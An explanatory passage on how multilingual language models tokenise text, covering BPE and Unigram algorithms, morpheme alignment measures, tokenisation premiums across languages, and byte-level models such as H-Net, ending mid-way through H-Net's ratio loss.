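# Interpreting learned tokenisation and internal structure in multilingual language models

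## Language models, tokens and what learning without labels means

A language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Large language models do this with a neural network of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. They learn most of what they learn about language by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous corpus. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) call this stage pretraining in their widely used textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*. A multilingual language model is trained the same way on text in several languages, sometimes several dozen.

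The resulting models can translate, make a verb agree with a distant subject, and answer a question in one language from a document in another, although nobody programmed a grammar of any of these languages into them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

Interpretability research tries to find out what language models have learned. For multilingual models, it comes down to three questions. The first is what pieces of text the model receives, since a statistical procedure chose them rather than a linguist. The second is what the model builds from those pieces, which could include words, meanings, grammatical categories or some record of the language it is processing. The third is how anyone could tell that a description of this internal structure is right, when there is no human-made design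 to compare it with.

### From text to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in a stack of similar layers. A separate program, the tokeniser, first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a word, part of a word, a character or a byte, the unit in which computers store text.

OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* uses the example sentence "tiktoken is great!", where tiktoken is the name of the company's tokeniser. The vocabulary of the company's GPT-4o model splits the sentence into six tokens: "t", "ikt", "oken", " is", " great" and "!". Each space is part of the token that follows it. Each token has a number in the vocabulary, and the model receives only the list of numbers, 83, 8251, 2488, 382, 2212, 0. The common words are single tokens, while the unusual name is split into three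 fragments that mean nothing on their own.

Tokenisation can be stranger in other scripts. The nine-character Japanese birthday greeting お誕生日おめでとう takes 14 tokens in GPT-3's vocabulary and 8 in the newer GPT-4o's. Even the newer vocabulary splits the three bytes of the character 誕 across two tokens. The next two characters, 生日, form a single token. They are the Chinese word for "birthday", but in Japanese they are only the end of the longer word 誕生日.

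Suppose the six English tokens enter a model of the size used in *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) for experiments on multilingual training data, with 24 layers and a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens. (Those models use a vocabulary from Google, which would number the tokens differently, but the steps are the same.) The model first looks up each token in a table that holds a vector of 2,048 numbers, called an embedding, for each vocabulary entry. Training sets these numbers, which make up about a quarter of the model's 2.15 billion parameters. At this point, the vector for "oken" is the same in every text that contains that token.

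The layers then change it. Each layer consists of an attention block and an MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron", an old name for a simple neural network). Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez and colleagues write the work of layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the vectors at all token positions as they come out of the layer below.

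Attention moves information between positions. The block uses the vector at each position to compute three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. It compares each position's query with the keys at that position and the others, and turns the matches into weights that add up to one. It then uses these weights to average the values and adds the result to the vector at the querying position. In models that generate text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Each layer has several attention heads, 32 in the example model, which do this in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. The vector at "oken" can receive information about the preceding "t" and "ikt" only through attention.

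The MLP block processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to produce a much longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by another matrix to restore the original length.

The plus signs in the formula matter a good deal for interpretation. Neither block replaces the vector it receives; each adds something to it. After any number of layers, the vector at a position therefore equals the embedding plus everything the blocks have added so far:

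$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\bigl(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\bigr)$$

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and they call its value after a particular layer a hidden state. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) set out this view of transformers. With it, researchers can split a result into contributions from single blocks, although these are not independent, because what a late block adds depends on what earlier blocks have added.

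*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the residual stream as a shared memory for all layers. At the first layer it encodes little beyond the identity of the current token. By the last layer, one multiplication is enough to extract the prediction: a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix, turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, 262,144 of them in the example. A function called softmax converts the scores $z$ into probabilities,

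$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

so that all of them are positive and sum to one. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the result with the opening "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

### The next-token loss

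Training needs a measure of how bad a prediction was. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, the next-token loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over every position in the text. After "So long and thanks for", the loss is 0.82 if the next token is "all" and 2.53 if it is "that". A model that spread its probability evenly over 262,144 tokens would have a loss of about 12.5 at every position. Training adjusts the parameters after each batch to lower the average. Wiegmann, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Models* that when the same opening continues differently across enough documents, the network learns the distribution of continuations.

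The training text needs no annotation because it already contains the right answers. The loss formula has no terms for nouns, word boundaries or languages. A model can still lower its loss by keeping an internal record of whether the subject is plural, since this shifts probability from "is" to "are" in the right places. But the loss depends only on the output probabilities, so two models that compute the same probabilities in quite different ways have the same loss. A low loss is therefore no evidence that a model has organised language the way a grammar book does.

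### What people leave out and what they put in

"Without labels" means that in pretraining nobody supplies word boundaries, parts of speech, translation pairs or language tags for the model to learn from. People are still involved in the process, and the text itself may still contain such information.

A model's developers choose the algorithm that learns the token vocabulary, the corpus it learns from, the vocabulary's size and the rules that split text beforehand (at spaces, for instance). These choices can favour a language before the model is trained. *MoTo* (2026), a proposal to give each language its own tokeniser, notes that a language that dominates the tokeniser's corpus will dominate the vocabulary, whatever its size.

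People also fix the architecture and the mix of languages. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a model on nine languages, drawing half of its text from English and a sixteenth from each of the other eight. Fixing the mix does not fully determine what the model trains on. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) sampled documents without regard to the tokeniser, but the choice of tokeniser still shifted each language's share of the training text, measured in bytes. Chinese ended up 38% above its sampled share under one tokeniser, and Tamil ended up 41% below its own under a tokeniser trained only on English.

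Language tags only partly count as labels. Körner and colleagues could set their language proportions only because the corpus was already sorted by language. The sorting determines which documents enter a batch, but the model receives only token numbers, with no marker for French or Indonesian. In *MoTo*, by contrast, a language label selects the tokeniser for each text.

The claim about translation pairs needs the most care, because web pages contain many translations that nobody put there for a language model. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, examined the training data of PaLM, a large Google model, and found over 30 million unintended translation pairs across at least 44 languages. Körner and colleagues, who likewise added no parallel text, searched their own training data for sentences that matched across languages and found rates from 0.24%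 for Chinese and Indonesian to 1.61% for English and Spanish.

Even small amounts of mixed-language text matter a great deal for translation. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.35 billion parameters on English plus German, Spanish or French, with and without documents that mix two languages. The mixed documents made up about 2% of the corpus, and only 14% of them were real translations, such as thesis abstracts in two languages, dictionary entries and holiday listings. Removing all the mixed documents cut the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human reference translations. Restoring only the translations raised the score to 20.2, while restoring only the far larger group of documents that switch between languages without translating raised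 it to 12.4.

Part of the collapse occurred because the model often failed to write in the requested language. When asked for German, the model trained without mixed documents wrote German 44% of the time, compared with 87% for the model trained with them. The German it did write was also much worse, scoring 7.7 BLEU against 17.4, so its knowledge of which words correspond was weaker too. This suggests that accidental translations teach more than what a translation request looks like.

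In the same experiment, scores on tests of understanding and reasoning hardly changed, and scores for answering questions across languages fell by at most a tenth. So translation depends heavily on accidental labels, while much other cross-lingual ability seems not to need them, at least for four European languages in Latin script and models of this modest size. Briakou and colleagues found that accidental translations had less effect on translation ability as models grew.

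Some developers now add translations on purpose. Idahl and colleagues used translation systems to turn 155 million English web documents into about 4.8 trillion tokens of pretraining text in 36 languages. *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) continues a model's training on paired text. In one stage, Bengali gets about 950 million tokens of text paired with English and 131 million tokens of Bengali alone. A finding that some structure arose "without translation pairs" is therefore only as reliable as the record of the model's training data.

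Chatbots also learn directly from human judgement after pretraining. Developers first train them on requests paired with suitable answers, which is called instruction tuning, and then train them further to bring their behaviour into line with what people want.

### Decodable and used

An interpretation of a model is a claim in human terms that predicts what the model will do. For example, the claim that a model represents whether the subject is plural predicts that it will produce "are" after a plural subject, even when many singular nouns come between them. It also predicts that changing this representation will change the verb to "is". Some of what is inside a model may not be interpretable in this way. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that appears across different contexts, and they allow that some concepts may have no natural human description.

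The most common way to look for a concept in a model is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the model's hidden states. If the probe succeeds, the property is decodable, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change that information in the hidden states and check whether the output changes.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny transformers, with two layers and one attention head per layer, on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. The number of open brackets, or depth, runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in that string. On harder versions of the task, a probe's estimates of depth correlated with the true depth at roughly 0.67, but deleting the directions in the hidden state that carried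 depth did not reduce the model's accuracy. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random link.

A similar test on simple English sentences, with up to three distracting phrases between subject and verb, gave a similar result. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy on subject-verb agreement to chance in three of four training runs.

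When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the queries and keys instead, they found that the depth and distance signals help to determine where attention goes. Deleting information at one point tests only whether the model needs it from that point on, so depth can still matter earlier. The models are also far smaller than any practical language model, and matching a bracket to its partner suits a single attention link unusually well.

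Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the hidden states at the objects' positions for those from another image flipped the answer, although probes found little information about the count there. In the last layer, probes could read the count from those positions, but the same kind of swap no longer affected the answer, so probes alone would have pointed to the wrong layer.

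## How a subword vocabulary is learned, and what its pieces correspond to

Nearly all current tokenisers learn their vocabulary with byte-pair encoding (BPE), an algorithm introduced in 1994 to compress data. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it for translation systems, which at the time could produce only words from a fixed list. They looked at 100 rare words in their German training text and found that a translator could work out most of them from smaller parts, including 56 compounds and 21 names. They hoped that a network could do the same with subwords. However, the algorithm only counts pairs of neighbouring symbols and uses no information about compounds or names.

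### Byte-pair encoding

BPE training starts by splitting every word in the corpus into characters. It then repeatedly counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs and merges the most frequent pair into a new token throughout the corpus. Each merge adds one token to the vocabulary, so the developer sets the vocabulary's size by choosing the number of merges.

Suppose a corpus contains only the English word "the", 20 times, and three Turkish words: "evler" (houses) 6 times, "evde" (in the house) 4 times and "eller" (hands) 3 times. A linguist would divide each Turkish word into a noun and an ending, as ev-ler, ev-de and el-ler. BPE starts from the seven letters in these words and proceeds as follows.

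| Merge | Pair joined | Count | "evler" | "evde" | "eller" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t + h | 20 | e v l e r | e v d e | e l l e r |
| 2 | th + e | 20 | e v l e r | e v d e | e l l e r |
| 3 | e + v | 10 | ev l e r | ev d e | e l l e r |
| 4 | l + e | 9 | ev le r | ev d e | e l le r |
| 5 | le + r | 9 | ev ler | ev d e | e l ler |
| 6 | ev + ler | 6 | evler | ev d e | e l ler |

The first and fourth merges were ties, because "h" and "e" were also neighbours 20 times at the first and "e" and "r" were also neighbours 9 times at the fourth. The example breaks each tie by taking the pair that comes first in the word.

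After the fifth merge, the tokeniser divides "evler" into "ev" and "ler", as a linguist would. The piece "ler" became a token because it occurs in two different nouns and is therefore frequent; the procedure uses no information about plurals. The sixth merge removes the boundary, because "ev" followed by "ler" is now the most common pair left. The seventh merge is another tie, between two pairs in "evde". Joining "d" and "e" would give the correct division ev|de, while joining "ev" and "d" would give evd|e.

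The first two merges come from English because "the" occurs more often than all the Turkish words combined. If training stopped there, the vocabulary would have a token for an English word but only single letters for Turkish.

The tokeniser splits new text by applying the merges in the order it learned them. "Evlerde" (in the houses), which is not in the corpus, becomes evler|d|e. Small design choices can change these results. For example, Sennrich and colleagues put a marker at the end of each word, which would make the first merge here "e" plus the marker, a pair that occurs 24 times.

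### The Unigram model

BPE never undoes a merge. The main alternative, which Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*, proposed, works in the opposite direction: it starts with far too many tokens and removes the least useful ones. It is called the Unigram model because it treats each token as independent of its neighbours. The probability of a segmentation $\mathbf{x} = (x_1, \dots, x_k)$ is then just the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

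$$P(\mathbf{x}) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} p(x_i)$$

The same text usually has many possible segmentations. Kudo lists five for "Hello World", which begin with "Hell", "H", "He" and so on. Training looks for the vocabulary and the token probabilities that make the corpus as probable as possible when all segmentations $\mathcal{S}(X)$ of each text $X$ count:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{X}\log\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in\mathcal{S}(X)}P(\mathbf{x})$$

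No practical method solves this for the vocabulary and the probabilities at once, so Kudo alternates between them. The seed vocabulary contains every character and many frequent strings. With the vocabulary fixed, expectation-maximisation estimates how often each token occurs, averaged over all segmentations, and turns these counts into new probabilities. The algorithm then calculates how much $\mathcal{L}$ would fall without each token, keeps the tokens with the largest falls (the top 80%, for example), and repeats both steps until the vocabulary reaches the intended size. It always keeps single characters, so that any word made of known characters has at least one segmentation.

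This method gives a different result for the Turkish example. Suppose the vocabulary has shrunk to "the", "evler", "ev", "ler", "de", "el" and the single letters, each letter with a probability of 0.001. If only the best segmentation of each word counts, the corpus has 40 tokens. The probability of "evler" is then 6/40, or 0.15, while that of ev|ler is 0.1 × 0.075 = 0.0075, which is 20 times less. Removing "evler" would lower the log-likelihood by 6 × ln 20, or about 18. Removing "el", the piece with the next smallest effect, would lower it by about 34, because "el" would have to be split into two rare letters. The method therefore removes "evler" first, which restores the boundary between the noun and its plural ending.

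The finished tokeniser normally chooses the most probable segmentation. It can also sample others at random while the model is training, which was Kudo's original purpose. A translation model trained on several segmentations of the same word translated unusual text better.

### Bytes and splitting rules

Both algorithms need a set of smallest units. If these are characters, the tokeniser replaces any character that was missing from its corpus with a single "unknown" token. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, found that the tokeniser of Tucano, a Brazilian model for Portuguese, replaces up to half of a text in a non-Latin script with this token. The model then cannot recover the original text.

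Most current tokenisers avoid this by using bytes. UTF-8, the standard encoding, uses one byte for a basic Latin letter and three for most characters in the Hindi, Tamil and Chinese scripts. Since there are only 256 possible bytes, a vocabulary that includes them all can represent any text. Byte-level BPE starts from bytes and builds characters by merging them, so a character can end up split across tokens, as 誕 is across two in GPT-4o's vocabulary. Other vocabularies start from characters and use bytes only for characters that have no token of their own, a method called byte fallback.

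The usual splitting rule cuts the text at spaces and around punctuation before the algorithm counts anything, and merges cannot cross these cuts. "It is" can never become one token, however common it is. *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025) drops this restriction, so its algorithm learns tokens such as "of the". Chinese and Japanese have no spaces between words, so the algorithm learns their subwords from almost unsegmented sentences, as Kudo notes.

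### Subwords and morphemes

To compare tokens with morphemes, researchers need a reference division of each word into morphemes. They usually report boundary recall, the share of true morpheme boundaries where the tokeniser cuts, and boundary precision, the share of the tokeniser's cuts that fall on a true boundary. If the reference division is book|s and the tokeniser produces boo|k|s, recall is 1 and precision is 1/2. Recall alone is easy to inflate, because a tokeniser that cuts every word into letters has perfect recall.

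The difference between BPE and Unigram in the toy example also appears at full scale, at least in English. Land and Pinter (2025), in *Which Pieces Does Unigram Tokenization Really Need?*, trained both on the same text with vocabularies of about 32,000 tokens. Unigram's recall of English morpheme boundaries was 0.611 and BPE's was 0.186, although both needed almost the same number of tokens to encode the text (54.0 and 53.8 million). As the vocabulary grew from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, BPE's recall fell from 0.221 to 0.165, while Unigram's stayed above 0.6. When Land and Pinter replaced Unigram's pruning step with a simpler one that discards the least probable tokens, Unigram's recall at 32,000 tokens dropped to 0.514.

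Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor (2025), in *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages*, asked whether any of this affects the finished model. They extended the MorphScore test from 22 languages to 70, using a public collection of grammatically annotated texts that gives each word's dictionary form. The longest string that a word shares with its dictionary form counts as the stem, and anything before or after it counts as a prefix or suffix, so "launched" splits into "launch" and "ed". This method works only for languages that build words by adding pieces. The test therefore leaves out Arabic, Hebrew and Amharic, which often change the vowels inside a root instead, and most languages with few endings, such as Chinese, Vietnamese and Thai.

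The tokenisers of five widely used model families did poorly, with average recall ranging from 0.33 to 0.56 and precision from 0.11 to 0.23. At least three quarters of their cuts therefore did not fall on a boundary in the test. Llama 2's tokeniser had the highest recall, probably because it splits words into very small pieces.

Arnett and colleagues then compared these scores with the results of five models on seven tasks. Morphological alignment explained 2.4% of the variation in performance when measured by recall and 0.5% when measured by precision. Models did slightly worse in languages where the tokens matched morphemes better. The researchers do not regard this as conclusive, since earlier studies had conflicting results.

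Researchers have also objected to the way MorphScore measures alignment. Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, criticise an earlier study by Arnett and Benjamin Bergen that used the 22-language version of MorphScore. That study compared agglutinative languages such as Turkish and Finnish, which string together suffixes that usually have one meaning each, with fusional languages such as Spanish and Russian, where a single ending often carries several meanings. It concluded that models have more trouble with agglutinative languages because, when the data is measured fairly, they train on less of it for those languages, and that the type of morphology is not the cause.

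Poelman and colleagues object first that the test checks only the boundary between the stem and its suffixes. Turkish "arabaları" consists of "araba" (car), a plural "lar" and a case or possessive ending "ı". The split araba|ları gets a perfect score although it leaves the two suffixes joined. When the researchers checked words of three or more morphemes, tokenisers missed the boundaries between suffixes far more often than the one after the stem in nearly every language. In Hungarian, for instance, recall was 71% after the stem and 44% between suffixes.

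They also reject perplexity as the measure of performance. Perplexity is the exponential of the next-token loss, and it depends on both the text and how the tokeniser splits it. In their invented example, a Spanish model has a perplexity of 20 on a question about playing chess, while an English model has 22 on one correct translation and 18 on another, so the choice of translation determines which model looks better. Finally, Arnett and Bergen changed the languages, vocabulary sizes and training data between hypotheses, and only three languages appeared in all three of their tests.

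The 70-language study avoids some of these problems by using task scores instead of perplexities and reporting precision as well as recall. But it still treats everything after the stem as one suffix, so it doesn't measure whether a tokeniser separates a chain of Turkish endings, and it counts some real boundaries between suffixes as errors. Its weak result is good evidence that cutting at the stem does little for performance, but much weaker evidence about morphology in general.

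Poelman and colleagues suggest measuring how many different tokens can follow a given token within a word. On the same parliamentary speeches, the average was 2.1 for English, 4.0 for German and 7.1 for Finnish. They hypothesise that more possible continuations make prediction harder for language models, but they did not test this on models.

Reference divisions are a problem in their own right. One standard database divides German "Wolkenkratzer" (skyscraper) into Wolke-n-kratz-er and another leaves it whole. Stephen and Libovický (2026), in *Evaluating Morphological Plausibility of Subword Tokenization via Statistical Alignment with Morpho-Syntactic Features*, propose a score that needs no divisions at all, only a list of grammatical features for each word, such as noun, plural or past tense. Such lists exist for 169 languages. They use IBM Model 1, an early machine-translation method that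 learns which words of one language go with which words of another, to estimate the probability $P(f \mid s)$ of a feature $f$ given a subword $s$. In the toy corpus, "ler" always occurs in plurals, so its link with the plural would be strong. For each word $w$, they average these probabilities over every pairing of its subwords $S_w$ with its features $F_w$:

$$\mathrm{score}(w) = \frac{\sum_{s\in S_w}\sum_{f\in F_w}P(f\mid s)}{|S_w|\,|F_w|}$$

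The tokeniser's score is the mean of this number over all words.

In nine of the ten languages Stephen and Libovický tried, this score correlated with boundary recall across tokenisers at between 0.72 and 0.98. In Hungarian the correlation was only 0.15. The score was hardly related to precision, and in English that correlation was strongly negative, so a tokeniser can score well while cutting words into too many pieces. They did not compare the score with model performance. On their measure, too, Unigram generally did better than BPE, and small vocabularies better than large ones.

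A subword is a frequent string. It matches a morpheme when the morpheme occurs frequently in many combinations and the vocabulary is too small to include the combinations themselves.

### Inferring the training data

Because the merges reflect counts, their order gives away something about the text behind them. Suppose someone has the merge list from the toy example and samples of English and Turkish, but not the corpus itself. Every word in the English sample contains "th", and 10 of the 13 words in the Turkish sample contain "ev". If a share $\alpha$ of the corpus's words was English, then "th" could only have come before "ev" if $\alpha \ge \tfrac{10}{13}(1-\alpha)$. English must therefore have made up at least 43% of the words. (The true share is 20 out of 33, or 61%.)

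A real vocabulary provides many thousands of such constraints. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, write one for each merge and each pair that lost to it. If $m^{(t)}$ is the pair merged at step $t$ and $c^{(t)}_{i,p}$ is the number of times pair $p$ occurs in a sample of language $i$ after the earlier merges, then

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, c^{(t)}_{i,m^{(t)}} \;\ge\; \sum_i \alpha_i\, c^{(t)}_{i,p} \quad \text{for every other pair } p$$

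The samples never match the original corpus exactly, so some of the constraints conflict. A linear program, a standard optimisation method, finds the shares $\alpha_i$ that violate the constraints least. When Hayase and colleagues trained tokenisers on known mixtures of up to 112 languages, the estimated share of each language was typically off by about 0.02 percentage points.

They then applied the method to commercial tokenisers and estimated that GPT-2's corpus was 99% English and GPT-3.5's was 63% computer code. For GPT-4o, they estimated that 39% of the corpus was text in languages other than English, with 68 languages each making up at least 0.1%. These estimates are from 2024, but *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) lists GPT-4o's vocabulary for OpenAI's GPT-5 family as well.

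The estimates concern the tokeniser's corpus, whose proportions may differ from those of the model's corpus. They also assume that the merge list is the direct product of BPE training, which is not always true. According to *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025), Llama 3's list appears to be an older OpenAI list with extra merges for other languages. Hayase and colleagues noticed this and used only the last 27,744 merges, for which they estimated 48% non-English text. The method also depends on the order of the merges, and *Train It and Forget It* (2025) points out that a vocabulary without its merge list reveals less. Instead of estimating proportions, *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* uses tokenisers to infer whether a given dataset was in the corpus.

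### Under-trained tokens

When a tokeniser is trained on a different corpus from the model, its vocabulary can contain tokens that hardly ever appear in the model's training data. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a username that became a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary. Training barely adjusts the embeddings of such tokens, so they can make a model produce nonsense.

In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) use a model's parameters to find tokens that may be under-trained. In many models, the input embedding of an unused token stays close to its small starting value or shrinks towards zero, so an unusually short vector suggests that the token is under-trained. When a model uses the same table for input and output embeddings, they instead look for embeddings that resemble those of tokens known to be unused. They then prompt the model to repeat each suspicious token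 and count the token as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1%. In the models they tested, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

Differences between the corpus used to train the tokeniser and the one used to train the model explain much of the variation in the number of under-trained tokens. GPT-NeoX's tokeniser was trained on the same corpus as the model, and the test confirmed 10 under-trained tokens. OLMo, a later model trained on other data, uses the same tokeniser and has 178. GPT-J also uses an earlier model's vocabulary, that of GPT-2, and has 200, compared with 49 and 67 in two sizes of GPT-2.

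BPE also creates such tokens without any mismatch, because it keeps the tokens from intermediate merges in its vocabulary. In the toy corpus, "th" is in the vocabulary, but after the second merge it occurs only inside "the", so a model trained on that corpus would never receive it. " TheNitrome" is a similar leftover in GPT-2, from the username " TheNitromeFan". In byte-level vocabularies, the leftovers can be incomplete characters, which matters most for scripts with several bytes per character.

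### Unequal token counts

The same content needs more tokens in some languages than in others. In 2023, Petrov and colleagues named the ratio of a language's token count to the English count for the same content the "tokenisation premium". Serval reports that they found premiums of up to 15. A high premium makes a model more expensive to use, since companies charge by the token, and it reduces how much text fits into the model's input.

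Serval measured premiums for current tokenisers on professional translations of the same English news stories. The median premium across 124 translations ranged from 1.69 to 2.15, depending on the tokeniser. The table gives some of his results; OpenAI's column is for the GPT-4o vocabulary.

| Language | DeepSeek | Gemma 3 | Llama 3 | Mistral | OpenAI | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.55 | 1.41 | 1.58 | 1.31 | 1.36 | 1.56 |
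| Chinese (simplified) | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 1.26 | 1.03 |
| Arabic | 1.70 | 1.52 | 1.73 | 1.30 | 1.43 | 1.66 |
| Hindi | 2.90 | 1.34 | 2.63 | 1.84 | 1.61 | 4.56 |
| Wolof | 1.75 | 1.64 | 1.78 | 1.73 | 1.62 | 1.79 |
| Khmer | 6.46 | 2.43 | 8.50 | 14.32 | 3.24 | 6.27 |

A premium only compares languages within one tokeniser. Claude's current tokeniser has a moderate French premium of 1.45, but it splits all the text into smaller pieces than the other tokenisers do. It uses 84,000 tokens for the English stories, compared with 52,000 to 54,000 for the others.

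Newer vocabularies have helped some languages much more than others. On the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Câmara found that the premium for Hindi fell from 5.41 in OpenAI's 2023 vocabulary to 1.53 in the 2024 one. The premium for Tamil fell from 9.55 to 2.31, but for Amharic it fell only from 9.99 to 6.76. Script alone does not explain these differences between languages. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) found that in the GPT-4o vocabulary, Yoruba, which uses Latin letters, has a higher premium (2.37) than Bengali (1.56).

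A language's token premium depends partly on its share of the tokeniser's training corpus. Serval trained small tokenisers on English and French parliamentary debates, varying only the proportions of the two languages. The French premium was about 1.8 with no French in the corpus and 1.17 with a quarter French. Going from a quarter to three quarters French reduced the French token count by only another 2.3% and increased the English count by 3.8%.

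But equal shares would not give every language the same token count. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained about 7,000 single-language tokenisers covering 97 languages. Even with the same amount of training text and vocabulary size, the languages needed very different numbers of tokens for the same content. For seven of the worst-affected languages, training on translations of the same text changed the counts by only about 1%. Larger vocabularies lowered the counts but did not narrow the gaps.

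Giving each language its own vocabulary size did narrow the differences between languages. So did allowing merges across spaces, since languages differ in how many spaces they use to say the same thing. Some common splitting rules also treat the vowel signs of Hindi, Tamil and Sinhala as separate symbols, which breaks up written characters before BPE starts.

The differences that remained after these changes were related to the length of the texts and the number of bytes per character. Replacing the learned vocabulary with raw bytes would therefore not equalise the counts either. The same content takes about 3.5 times as many bytes in Burmese as in English, and 3.9 times as many in Shan, another language of Myanmar.

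## Models that learn where to divide the text

A model that reads raw bytes needs no learned vocabulary, but English text is four to five times longer in bytes than in tokens. ByT5, an early byte-level model from Google, runs all its layers on every byte, which takes a lot of computation. Newer designs group the bytes inside the model. Small networks read and write single bytes, and a much larger network runs only once per group. Some papers call these groups patches, and others call them chunks. The designs differ mainly in how they set the boundaries between groups.

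### Cutting where the next byte is hard to predict

Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, take the boundaries from a separate small language model that predicts the next byte. At each position they calculate the entropy of its prediction, which measures how uncertain it is:

$$H(x_i) = -\sum_{v} p_e(x_i = v \mid x_{<i})\,\log p_e(x_i = v \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $v$ runs over the 256 possible bytes and $p_e$ is the small model's probability. The entropy is zero if one byte is certain and highest if all are equally likely. A new chunk starts wherever the entropy exceeds a threshold. In a second version, it starts wherever the entropy rises by more than a set amount from one byte to the next.

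In a sentence about *Game of Thrones* that ends with "George R.R. Martin", the entropy is high at "G" and again at "e", then stays low to the end of the name, so the chunks are "G" and "eorge R.R. Martin". This division has no linguistic basis, but it saves computation because the large network does not have to run again for letters that are easy to predict.

Like a tokeniser, the small model runs before the main model processes the text. With the same amount of training computation, the researchers' models matched Llama 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters.

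### Dynamic chunking in H-Net

Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, train the boundaries together with the rest of the model. The simplest version of their architecture, H-Net, works as follows.

An encoder with four layers first turns each byte into a vector $\hat{x}_t$ that also carries information about earlier bytes. (These layers are of a type called Mamba-2, which is cheaper than attention on long sequences.) A component called the router then compares each vector with the one before it. It multiplies them by two learned matrices to get a query $q_t$ and a key $k_{t-1}$, and computes a boundary score from the angle between them:

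$$p_t = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{q_t^\top k_{t-1}}{\lVert q_t\rVert\,\lVert k_{t-1}\rVert}\right)$$

The score is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they point in opposite directions. A chunk starts wherever the score is at least 0.5.

H-Net then keeps only the vector at the first byte of each chunk and discards the others. The main network, a transformer with most of the model's parameters, processes this shorter sequence. Afterwards the model has to return to single bytes. It first blends each output $\hat{z}_j$ of the main network with the previous result, according to the boundary score $P_j$ of that chunk:

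$$\bar{z}_j = P_j\,\hat{z}_j + (1-P_j)\,\bar{z}_{j-1}$$

A chunk with a score of 1 keeps its own vector, while a chunk with a score of 0.5 gets the average of its own vector and the previous chunk's blended vector. The model copies each chunk's blended vector to every byte position in the chunk, adds a transformed version of the encoder's vector for that byte, and passes the sum to a small decoder that predicts the next byte.

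Blending makes the boundaries learnable. Training changes parameters in small steps, and a yes-or-no boundary doesn't indicate which small step would help. With blending, the prediction also depends smoothly on the scores. When Hwang and colleagues removed the blending, the amount of compression fluctuated severely during training and predictions became much worse.

The next-byte loss alone could lead the model to cut at every byte or hardly at all. H-Net therefore adds a second term, the ratio loss:

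$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{N}{N-1}\bigl((N-1)FG + (1-F)(1-G)\bigr)$$

$F$ is the share of positions where the model cuts, $G$ is the average boundary score, and $N$ is the target number of bytes per chunk. If $N$ is 6 and $F$ equals $G$, the term is 1 when the model cuts at one position in six, 1.2 when it almost never cuts, and 6 when it cuts at every byte.

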